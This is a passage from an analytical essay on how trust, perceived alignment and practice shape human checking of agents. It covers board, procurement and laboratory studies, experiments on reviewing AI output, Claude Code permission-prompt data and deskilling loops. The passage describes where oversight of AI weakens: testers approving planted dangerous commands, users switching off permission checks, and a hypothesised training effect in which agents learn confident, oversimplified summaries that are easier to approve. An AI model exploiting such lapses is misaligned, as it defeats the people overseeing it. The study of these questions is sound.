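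Fracassi and Tate then looked at acquisitions, which chief executives often initiate but boards must approve. Companies with more connected directors made more acquisitions. This held when they followed the same company over time, and when they used deaths and retirements to isolate changes in the board. On average, merger bids by highly connected companies lost their shareholders $473 million, $354 million more than bids by other companies. The losses were concentrated in companies where shareholders had weak rights.

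The dollar figures are weaker evidence than the results from deaths and retirements. They come from comparing the bids of two groups of companies, and a powerful chief executive might both prefer familiar directors and make worse acquisitions. Fracassi and Tate also inferred weaker monitoring from what the boards approved, without observing the boards at work. Directors could have studied a bad merger closely and still voted for it out of loyalty.

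A director's tie to the chief executive is different from congruence between the chief executive and shareholders. A director who belongs to the same golf club may trust the chief executive's judgement more, find it awkward to object, or share an enthusiasm for expansion, but none of these makes the chief executive more likely to propose what shareholders want. In the payments example, the closest equivalent would be a clerk who reviews the software's runs and is friends with the vendor's salesman. If he reads fewer invoices because of that friendship, the company loses protection and gets nothing in return, whereas software that better matched the company's priorities would at least propose better runs.

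The study is therefore evidence about perceived alignment without actual alignment, or about reviewers who side with the agent. It shows that familiarity can weaken oversight at great expense. It also tests the friendly-boards argument that a chief executive shares more with directors who are less likely to interfere. Fracassi and Tate acknowledge that ties could help information flow, but in their data any benefit was too small to keep company value from falling.

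Ties between directors and the chief executive did less damage when shareholders could more easily challenge or replace management. This also suggests that other safeguards can make up for a lax reviewer.

### Trust, procurement and party control

Studies of firms and governments cover larger organisations, but their measures are less closely related to checking. For *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen collected data on how much freedom headquarters gave local plant managers over investment, hiring, production and sales at almost 4,000 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia. Firms headquartered in regions where people trusted each other more were significantly more likely to decentralise these decisions.

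Differences between regions could have many causes, so the researchers also looked within multinational companies. A parent company gave its foreign plants more freedom when people in its home country trusted people in the plant's country more. General trust is a proxy here for the belief that a local manager will do what headquarters would want. It could equally reflect confidence in the manager's competence, or an expectation that courts will punish fraud. The pattern fits the idea that principals loosen control over agents they trust. But decentralisation transfers a formal right to decide, and headquarters can still study the manager's accounts every week.

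*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, a 2021 paper by Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat, reports a field experiment on government purchasing. Working with the government of Punjab in Pakistan, they studied 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. One treatment shifted authority from the monitors who approved purchases to the officers who made them. This reduced the prices the government paid by 9% without reducing quality.

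The improvement was larger where the monitor tended to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year, which served as a sign of how badly the monitor was aligned with the government. This shows that checking can make the principal worse off when the reviewer is the bigger problem, and it supports the argument that a fall in checking need not do harm. The experiment doesn't show that better alignment leads to less checking, because it did not vary how well the officers were aligned.

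In politics, party can serve as a proxy for whether a legislature and the executive it oversees share goals. US studies disagree on whether Congress investigates the executive less when one party controls both. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that Congress held major investigations about as often under unified control as under divided control. In 2008, Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz used a broader count of investigations and found more of them under divided control.

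Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because a congressional majority from the president's party could hold fewer hearings for either of two reasons. It may expect agencies to pursue policies it likes, and so see little reason to investigate. It also has an electoral reason to avoid embarrassing the president, while the opposing party has an electoral reason to hold hearings that do. A finance manager whose bonus depended on the software's reputation would have the same mixed motives for checking it less.

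### Which part of the claim each study tests

The studies differ in how they measure alignment and in whether they examine checking, information gathering or the capacity to override.

| Study | What stood in for alignment | What people did differently | Part of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and colleagues | Principal's payoff from the agent's favourite | Searched about 8 points less when alignment was higher | Checking and information gathering combined |
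| Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues | Whether both wanted the same project | Monitored 29% of the time instead of 75%, with visible payoffs | Mainly information gathering |
| Fracassi and Tate | Directors' ties to the chief executive | Approved more acquisitions, with larger losses | Checking, inferred from outcomes |
| Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen | Trust between regions or countries | Gave plant managers more freedom | None directly |
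| Bandiera and co-authors | None for the agent; delays by the monitor | Paid lower prices once officers had more authority | None directly |
| Kriner and Schwartz | Party control of Congress and the presidency | Investigated less under shared control | Checking, mixed with electoral motives |

The two laboratory games give the most direct evidence, and their results point in the same direction. In the card game, one search reveals everything, so the results don't show whether people searched to check the agent's recommendation or to find alternatives. In the first 20 rounds of the monitoring game, managers could see what the recommended project was worth without paying, so they paid mainly to learn about the other two. The fall from 75% to 29% is therefore evidence that people become less interested in the options an aligned agent didn't recommend.

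None of these studies tests people's ability to override an agent. In both games, an informed player could replace the agent's choice with a better one by clicking on it. Searching also worked as well in the last round as in the first, even for a player who hadn't searched in between, so neither game accounts for the skill a finance manager might lose in a year without opening invoices.

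## Evidence from people reviewing the work of AI

The card games tested the effect of bringing preferences closer together, but the agents in them were people. Most experiments on people who review AI output change something else, such as the AI's accuracy, the name attached to its work or the reviewer's experience with it. These changes affect different parts of the checking condition, (1 − αe)B = g′(E). Accuracy changes e, while the name may change B, which is how much the reviewer feels she has at stake. Experience can change her beliefs about α and e, and how much effort checking takes. A fall in checking therefore supports the claim about alignment only if it was caused by a change in α or in her belief about α.

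### Calling the software an employee

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to oversight when companies give AI agents a job title and a place on the organisational chart. Their example is an invented accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts a recommendation for each, but can't release a payment until a manager signs. Of the 1,261 finance and human resources managers they surveyed, 23% said their company already listed AI agents on its charts.

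About a week later, 857 of these managers returned for an experiment. Each had 20 minutes to find errors that the researchers had planted in five documents, which were budgets for the finance managers and job descriptions for the others. The researchers told one group that the documents came from an AI tool, a second that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex. Everyone in a field saw the same documents, so the quality and alignment of the work were the same in all three groups and only the framing varied.

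Among the 813 managers who passed an attention check, the label given to the work's author had no significant average effect on any of the main outcomes. Managers in the AI-tool group found only 41% of the errors. But the label seemed to matter at companies that listed AI agents on their organizational charts. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a trade-press article on the July 2026 version of the study, reports that error detection at these companies was 16% lower when the author was labeled an AI employee instead of an AI tool. The fuller estimates below come from a March draft the researchers marked as preliminary.

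| Outcome | No AI on the chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | AI on the chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, out of 100 | 49 | +1.5 | 44 | −6.9 |
| Errors found | 42% | +1.5 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Requested further review, at a possible cost | 45% | −3.1 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 62% | +0.5 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
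| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | 12% | +1.7 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

The 16% refers to the accuracy score, which combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of her corrections that were justified. Requests for further review rose from 50% to about 72%, a 44% increase.

When further review was free, 98% of the comparison group requested it, so Wiles and colleagues relied on a version with financial incentives. A manager earned a reward for requesting review if she had found fewer than half the errors, and paid a penalty if she had found most of them. Here, the AI-employee label made managers at companies with AI on the chart about 17 percentage points more likely to make the right choice. Part of that gain is automatic, because requesting review is more often the right choice for managers who miss more errors. Even so, many of these managers were not rubber-stamping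 the work. They found fewer errors themselves but more often asked someone else to look, so the AI would gain real authority only if the next reviewer was careless too.

Wiles and colleagues, citing Aghion and Tirole, suggest that the employee label can shift real authority to whoever prepared the work by changing who feels responsible. Managers at companies with AI on the chart accepted 51% of the responsibility for an AI tool's documents and about 42% for an AI employee's. In the quadratic example, checking is proportional to the stakes. If a manager's stake were proportional to the responsibility she accepts, this 18% fall would reduce her checking by 18%, which is close to the 19% fall in the share of errors found. The match may be a coincidence, since both estimates are imprecise, but the example shows that checking could fall this much without any change in α or e. Emma Wiles told HCAMag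 that managers don't necessarily think the AI's work is good, but feel that it is "already not my job".

The descriptions differed in more than the job title. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and drafted the budgets with it. Those in the AI-employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier and had drafted the budgets itself. A manager might infer that an agent that has spent six months on her team knows her department's priorities, which would raise perceived congruence. But the human employee had also been there six months, and that label did not reduce error detection, so length of service alone probably doesn't explain the result.

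### How much weight the subgroup can bear

If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies with AI on their organizational chart, the subgroup contained about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The March draft estimates that the AI-employee label lowered accuracy scores by 8.4 points more at these companies than at others. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 points, so the difference could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. For requests for further review, the difference is 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 42).

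The draft's tables compare the two kinds of company on 24 outcomes. Four of the differences are significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about one. But these four results amount to only two findings, because the accuracy score includes the share of errors found, and the other two measures describe the same requests for review. None of the four would be significant if the researchers divided the 5% threshold by 24, although that correction is too strict when outcomes overlap this much.

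*AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the public registration of the trial, lists the main outcomes and three characteristics that the researchers planned to balance across the groups: the manager's field, how often she reviews other people's work and how often she uses AI. Organisational charts are not among them, and the full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers chose this subgroup before seeing the results.

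The finding is more credible because Wiles and colleagues asked about the charts in the first survey, before anyone saw a label. They also split the managers by AI use, industry and company size, and none of those splits produced the same pattern. The finding is a good reason to repeat the experiment with several hundred managers from such companies, but the 16% isn't a reliable estimate of how much checking a company would lose by giving its payment software a name and a job title.

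The study also does not show that putting AI on the chart caused the difference between companies. Wiles and colleagues randomised the label, but companies choose their own charts. Companies with AI on the chart were larger and more often in technology, and their managers held less senior posts. These managers were more likely to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66%, compared with 59% elsewhere), yet in the AI-tool group they found slightly fewer errors. The gap in errors found may be due to chance, but it is a reason to prefer planted errors to questionnaires as a measure of checking.

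Some summaries of the study omit the qualification. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), from BCG, the consulting firm whose researchers co-wrote the study, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, as though this applied to all of them. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Krass mentions the subgroup but writes that managers were most careful with a human's work, though in the March draft the human label changed the average accuracy score by 0.1 of a point.

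### Advisors that share a person's values

Park and colleagues came closer to varying alignment itself, because they based their three advisors on each participant's measured values. Participants most often chose to consult the advisor that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. They chose the fully matching advisor 31% of the time and the one that matched only in its recommendation 29% of the time.

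These results count against a simple version of the claim about authority, in which people hand more of it to an AI as its values approach their own. Participants refused to let any advisor act for them in 38% of cases, although one of the three matched both their values and the decision those values favoured. When they accepted an advisor, they chose almost equally among the three. They chose the fully matching advisor only 1.6 percentage points more often than the one that shared only their reasons, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +13, so the study could have missed a moderate preference.

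Refusals rose from 12% for consulting the advisor to 38% for letting it act. Participants considered the same six tasks in both cases, including answering a hostile comment and screening job candidates, so the rise reflects the advisor's role and not the kind of task. Refusals were 27% when the advisor would draft a message that the participant could edit before sending, though that figure comes from different situations.

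People with strong values were more reluctant to accept a draft. The refusal rate was 41% among the third of participants who ranked one value furthest above its rival, and 16% among the third with the weakest preferences. Refusals to let an advisor act were high in every group and showed no clear trend. Park and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory. The result for drafts would fit the authority model if people with strong values lose more from an unwanted choice, because in that model a larger potential loss raises the congruence an agent needs.

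The "opposite" recommendation was the opposite of the decision Park and colleagues inferred a participant would favour from her questionnaire scores. They did not ask what she would actually do. One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Someone who values caring for friends above achievement might still stay at home to prepare, so the "opposite" recommendation would have been right for her. Even an advisor that really disagreed with her could be worth consulting, because it might raise a consideration she had missed. She would lose nothing by listening, since she would still make the decision. But if an AI that acted for her disagreed in the same way, it would make a choice she didn't want.

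The study didn't measure how carefully people check an AI's work, because the tasks were hypothetical and participants had no work to inspect. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion scrutinised its reasoning less. That finding is closer to the claim, though agreeing with an AI on one answer is much narrower than believing it generally wants what you want.

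Neither Park and colleagues nor Wiles and colleagues varied value alignment, held accuracy fixed and then measured checking. An experiment combining their designs could do all three. Experimenters could give finance managers identical payment runs and the same record of the software's accuracy, but tell half of them that the software follows their company's priorities and the other half that it follows the vendor's. They could plant misread invoices in some runs and payments ranked contrary to company policy in others. A manager who believes the software shares her priorities has less reason to look for bad rankings, but no reason to expect fewer misread invoices. If managers in the first group missed more of both than those in the second, confidence in the software's values would be weakening their checks on its facts as well.

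### More accurate AI and less careful reviewers

Experiments on accuracy test the same incentive through e. In the best-known one, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), which predates ChatGPT, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. As the checking condition predicts, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and were more likely to pick whomever it recommended. They also judged the applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI.

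The checking condition does not predict that last result, because a principal who knows how reliable her agent is, and who bears all the consequences of its mistakes, cannot end up worse off when the agent improves. The recruiters may have overestimated the better AI, or they may have cared less about the outcome than an employer would. Either way, the experiment is stronger evidence that a more accurate AI reduces reviewers' effort than that it makes decisions worse in general.

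Reviewers can miss an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms along with classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The study didn't vary the system's overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether radiologists would rely more on a better system. Experience helped these radiologists, but it may not help everywhere. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the harmful effect of better AI came from the more experienced recruiters.

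People's willingness to delegate also depends partly on what they hear about AI's accuracy. Buteau's blog post *AI delegation is a management choice, not a capability test* describes an experiment in which company founders received either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI performance. The optimistic version raised their estimates of that performance by about 5 percentage points more than the pessimistic one, and raised their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4 points. But founders with similar estimates still differed widely in what they would delegate, so something besides perceived accuracy must explain the differences. Perceived alignment, the stakes, or a wish to stay in charge could be part of the explanation.

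Huang and colleagues point out that most empirical work on weakening oversight explains it through psychology or organisation, without modelling how much effort people choose to make. In the studies they cite, people scrutinise AI output less under time pressure, on complex tasks and when they have a lot to keep in mind, which are often the conditions where the AI is most likely to fail. If only the chance of an error mattered, people would check hard tasks more. They could be checking them less because hard tasks take more effort to check, or simply because they are tired. A company that wanted to restore checking would need to know the cause, because it could raise the reward for finding errors, but tired reviewers may need a shorter queue instead.

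### Approving a coding agent's actions

Records from coding agents show how people review an AI's actions over months of real work. Anthropic's Claude Code reads files, edits code and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, its default settings required the user to approve each action, much as the finance manager must sign each payment run.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission prompts. Like the rate at which managers overrule subordinates, that figure alone is little evidence of how carefully people check, because a careful user would also approve nearly every safe command. To learn whether users read what they approve, someone has to plant a command that users should reject.

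A research vendor working for Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic's classifier, which automatically reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that the classifier had let through.

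Testers also became less vigilant as prompts accumulated. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this, but so could sensible learning, because 50 harmless prompts are evidence that the next one is harmless too. The result shows that checking can drop by two thirds within one session while the agent stays the same, though it doesn't show what testers thought of the agent's values.

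The experiment may understate how carefully developers work on their own projects, where a destructive command would harm them. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, since it was announcing that the automated check would replace manual approval by default for most of its individual and team subscribers.

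Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. This may be because a plan covers many later actions and depends on what the user wants, so she has more to gain by reading it. Dividing her attention this way would fit the checking condition. However, the rates don't measure attention directly. Plans may need changing more often than the commands in permission prompts, and a user may reject a plan just to ask for a small revision.

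By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned permission prompts off entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions that run directly on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. These users gave up approval openly, but someone who clicks through every prompt without reading it looks like a careful reviewer in the records.

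Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the automated check contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose the mode themselves, and flagged sessions are unusual, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Both results suggest that approving individual commands had given these users little protection, so they gave up little when they stopped.

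### What changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, shows that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. New users interrupt 5% of turns (a turn is everything the agent does in response to one instruction), and experienced users interrupt about 9%.

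Anthropic interprets the gradual change as a sign of growing trust. It also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have needed time to find the settings they had wanted from the start. People who like the product are also more likely to keep using it long enough to count as experienced. The agent also improved while Anthropic was collecting data, so users may have checked less because it had become more accurate, more closely aligned, or both.

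The rise in interruptions fits contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval but the principal can still stop or reverse it, though with some loss. It doesn't prove that experienced users pay more attention overall, because new and experienced users can object in different ways. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt instead of interrupting. An experienced user who has turned off the prompts can object only by interrupting, possibly after the agent has done some damage.

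Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. When Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, compared with about 8 when users made most of the execution decisions.

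On these figures, users still choose most of the goals and Claude chooses most of the means, so real authority hasn't passed entirely to the agent. But choosing the means can also involve setting priorities. A finance manager might tell her software to protect fragile suppliers and leave it to work out which suppliers are fragile. The classifier would count her as the planner, although the software's definition of "fragile" could determine who gets paid. The classifier also works from the transcript, which shows who stated a decision but not whether that person understood the alternatives.

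People who know a subject well delegate more work with each instruction. Each prompt led to about five actions by Claude when the classifier rated the user a novice at the task, and about twelve when it rated the user an expert. Expertise here means knowledge of the task rather than of programming, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without being able to write the script.

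Experts also got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value and other differences, Anthropic found that novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

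These differences may exaggerate the value of expertise, because the classifier rated users partly on what they asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it, so catching a mistake would itself make a user look more expert. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who delegate the most have the least control. The experts let Claude carry out longer stretches of work and were better at recovering the work when it went wrong. Both depended on knowing the subject well enough to say what the result should be.

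## How people lose the ability to override

Claude Code's expert users could rescue a troubled session because they knew their subject. A finance manager who stops opening invoices may soon lose that kind of knowledge. In the one-period model, she would start checking again as soon as she learned that the software no longer shared her priorities. But if checking becomes harder when she is out of practice, a temporary reduction in checking can become permanent.

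### The loop in the payments example

Each time the manager signs a run without reading it, she falls further behind on her suppliers and out of practice at reading contracts, so her next check takes more effort. Because checking is no more useful to her than before, she does less of it, which makes later checks harder still.

In the quadratic example with e = 0.9, she is informed with probability E = (1 − 0.9α)/k, where k measures how much effort checking takes and starts at 1. Suppose she signs one run a week and stays in practice only if E is at least 0.3. If E is below 0.3, k rises by 10% before the next run. Otherwise, k falls by 10% a week until it is back at 1.

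She never falls out of practice at any α up to about 0.78. When α is 0.5, for example, she is informed 55% of the time. When α is 0.95, she starts out informed 14.5% of the time, and k rises every week.

| Weeks at an α of 0.95 | Effort of checking (k) | Chance she is informed | Chance if she learns that α has dropped to 0.5 | What happens after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 14.5% | 55% | Stays in practice |
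| 6 | 1.8 | 8.2% | 31% | Gets back into practice |
| 7 | 1.9 | 7.4% | 28% | Keeps losing practice |
| 26 | 11.9 | 1.2% | 4.6% | Keeps losing practice |

After seven weeks, she may check too little to recover, even if she knows that the software's goals match hers only half the time. The change between weeks six and seven is sudden because of the sharp cut-off at 0.3, and a real decline would be more gradual. She may also never learn that α has dropped. If it fell unannounced after 26 weeks, her own checks would have only about a 6% chance of ever catching an unwanted run.

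The process settles if there is a limit to how hard checking can get. If k cannot exceed 1.5, she ends up informed 9.7% of the time. News that α had dropped to 0.5 would raise this to 37%, enough for her to recover. If the limit on k is 3, she ends up informed 4.8% of the time, and the same news would raise this only to 18%, where she would stay.

Research on forgetting supports some limit. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which skill loss grew from almost nothing just after training to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. The curve Krakauer fits to these results levels off, with half the loss in cognitive skills occurring within about 48 days. But a loss in test performance can't be converted directly into a value of k.

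A far-sighted manager might check more than each run justifies, to stay in practice. At an α of 0.95, being informed 30% of the time would leave her payoff only 0.0015 lower than never checking. If α then fell to 0.5, her skill would add 0.15 to her payoff on every run. Staying in practice is therefore worthwhile if she expects α to be that low in more than about 1% of runs. She harms herself by losing the skill only if she ignores or underestimates this possibility. A clerk whose pay depends on this week's run has much less reason to consider that α might fall.

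### Why similar people can end up far apart

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a similar loop, but varies the AI's skill rather than its alignment. In the model, a person gains skill by doing tasks herself and loses it when she delegates. If she always delegates the same share of tasks, her skill settles at a single level. For example, if forgetting is twice as strong as learning, someone who delegates half her tasks ends up with a third of full skill.

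The outcome changes if she delegates more whenever the AI outperforms her. She then ends up either doing everything herself with full skill or delegating everything with no skill left, depending on how skilled she is and how much she delegates at the start. If she and the AI both start at half of full skill, she becomes dependent if she initially delegates more than a third of her tasks. If both start at 80% of full skill, she becomes dependent if she initially delegates more than 11%.

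Huang and Vishnoi assume that a person who keeps practising eventually outperforms the AI. For many tasks this is no longer true, so depending on the AI doesn't necessarily make the work worse. But a person who depends on it would still be less able to notice if its priorities stopped matching hers.

Krakauer also finds two stable outcomes. With his chosen parameters, a well-trained user's competence collapses once a tool's availability exceeds 87% of the maximum, and returns only when availability drops below 38%. He acknowledges that the evidence for two stable states is indirect. To test for them directly, researchers could raise and then lower a tool's availability for the same people, and check whether they regain their skill at the same level of availability where they lost it.

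*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) predicts that someone who has lost nearly all of a skill will recover it extremely slowly, because it assumes that learning a skill requires already having some of it. The paper estimates the speed of forgetting in medicine, education, navigation and aviation from one measured decline in each, and these declines cannot show whether people would recover.

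### Skill, knowledge, staff and access

The manager can lose the ability to override in several ways, and practice reverses only some of them. Skill at the task, such as reading a contract and working out what late payment would cost, fades over weeks or months and takes time to rebuild.

Knowledge of the particular case can disappear much faster. An excellent accountant who has not followed this month's payments won't know that one supplier is close to failing. She can catch up in an afternoon if the records are good, but she may not have that long before the payment run is due.

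The company may also take away her staff and time. If checks almost never change a payment, the finance director has good reason to move her two clerks to other work and shorten the approval window. She might then want to investigate a payment but lack the staff or time. Rebuilding her team would require a new budget and perhaps months of hiring and training.

Technical access is the power to stop, change or reverse a payment. A company that trusts its software might let it release payments directly and shut down the system staff used to make them by hand. A change of settings can remove the manager's access while she still has her skill and knowledge. Changing the settings back can restore her access, but it won't recover money that has already left the account.

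### What studies of skill have found

Most studies measure skill or attention. The best-known one is about colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The date determined whether the AI was on, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

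In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they performed without AI, a decline of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5).

The number of examinations also rose at the same time, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Even with AI, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, lower than before AI arrived. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, but they may also have been busier or seen patients with fewer adenomas. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

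The doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI. If so, they lost more attention than skill, and attention may return faster than skill would.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 doctors in Norway who did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations.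 Neither group's change was statistically significant.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because the doctors there were still using AI on other days. Their estimate for experienced doctors makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. But AI never improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

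Other colonoscopy research is also mixed. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors, and those who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

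Randomised experiments give stronger evidence of cause, but they mostly test skills that people are still learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did 48% better than those without it during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. They had failed to gain a skill, like a clerk who learns the job by approving the software's answers. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a tutor that guided students through the work largely prevented this harm.

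The effect can appear within one session. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give them the answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On three further problems, people who had used it did worse and were less persistent than people who had worked alone. Because the period was so short, missed practice and reduced effort are more likely explanations than forgetting.

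In another experiment, reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who struggled may have been more likely to ask.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* concludes that results like these do not establish lasting skill loss. It also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that found no decline after AI help ended. The evidence that people can do worse soon after using AI is much stronger than the evidence that they stay worse.

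These studies also leave out the last step of the loop, in which people check less because checking has become harder. Krakauer cites some support for that step from other fields. Pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence and so prefer the automation, and people who use an outside aid for one task become more likely to use one for the next.

### Whether overseeing AI weakens the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that a similar loop already affects people who supervise AI agents. They summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over on the rare occasions when it's necessary.

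AI agents make this harder by producing plans, actions and explanations faster than people can review them, so overseers take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but give developers little practice at finding errors that the tests miss.

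Mitchell and colleagues add that the AI may change too. If a company trains an agent on users' approvals, tired users who approve anything that sounds confident will reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Users will then find the next version's work easier to approve but no easier to judge. In the payments example, this could raise k even if the manager had lost no skill.

Mitchell and colleagues present this training effect as a possibility and have not measured it. Their evidence for the other steps includes research on essay writing with chatbots, programmers' accounts of their own work, and older research on automation. Much of it concerns people who rely on AI to do a task. It is weaker evidence that overseeing AI erodes people's abilities, because a manager who studies forty invoices a week is still getting practice.

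They also answer the objection that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. Nobody has demonstrated such alignment, they reply, and any system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. The payments example also suggests that alignment can be good enough to start the loop long before it is good enough to make oversight unnecessary. The manager falls out of practice once α passes 0.78, when the software's preferred run still differs from hers about a fifth of the time.

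### Competition and the supply of experts

A manager may understand all this and still be unable to afford more checking. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two bookkeeping firms compete for clients. If both check their AI's work, each earns 3. If neither does, each earns 2, because undetected errors make clients wary of both. If only one checks, it earns 1 while its cheaper rival earns 4. Each firm earns more by not checking, whatever the other does, so neither checks and both earn 2.

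Hila calls the wider result "delegation lock-in." Careful users start accepting AI output by default because they otherwise can't keep up with the majority who already do. As they delegate more, they become less able to evaluate the results.

The argument is theoretical, and Hila assumes the order of the payoffs. The assumption is plausible where clients can't tell checked work from unchecked work. But if the AI is aligned and accurate enough, two firms that don't check could each earn more than two that do, and there would be no dilemma while that remained true. Hila also describes outcomes in which a minority of users keep verifying or institutions impose standards, so lock-in is not inevitable.

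Catalini and colleagues consider whether an economy will have enough people who can verify tasks. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the outcome to become clear and divided by her experience. If her experience halves and her wage stays the same, verification costs twice as much.

Experience grows through education combined with practice, and otherwise fades. The model multiplies education by practice, so education adds nothing for someone who never practises. If experience fades by 10% a year, someone who stops practising loses half of it in about seven years.

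When companies automate routine work, junior staff lose the practice they used to learn from, a problem Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". A clerk who never matches invoices may never become a manager who can spot a bad payment run. Senior staff correct the AI's mistakes, and their corrections become training data for systems that can replace them. As AI output gets cheaper and people who can verify it become harder to find, the shortage of verification limits how much useful work AI can do.

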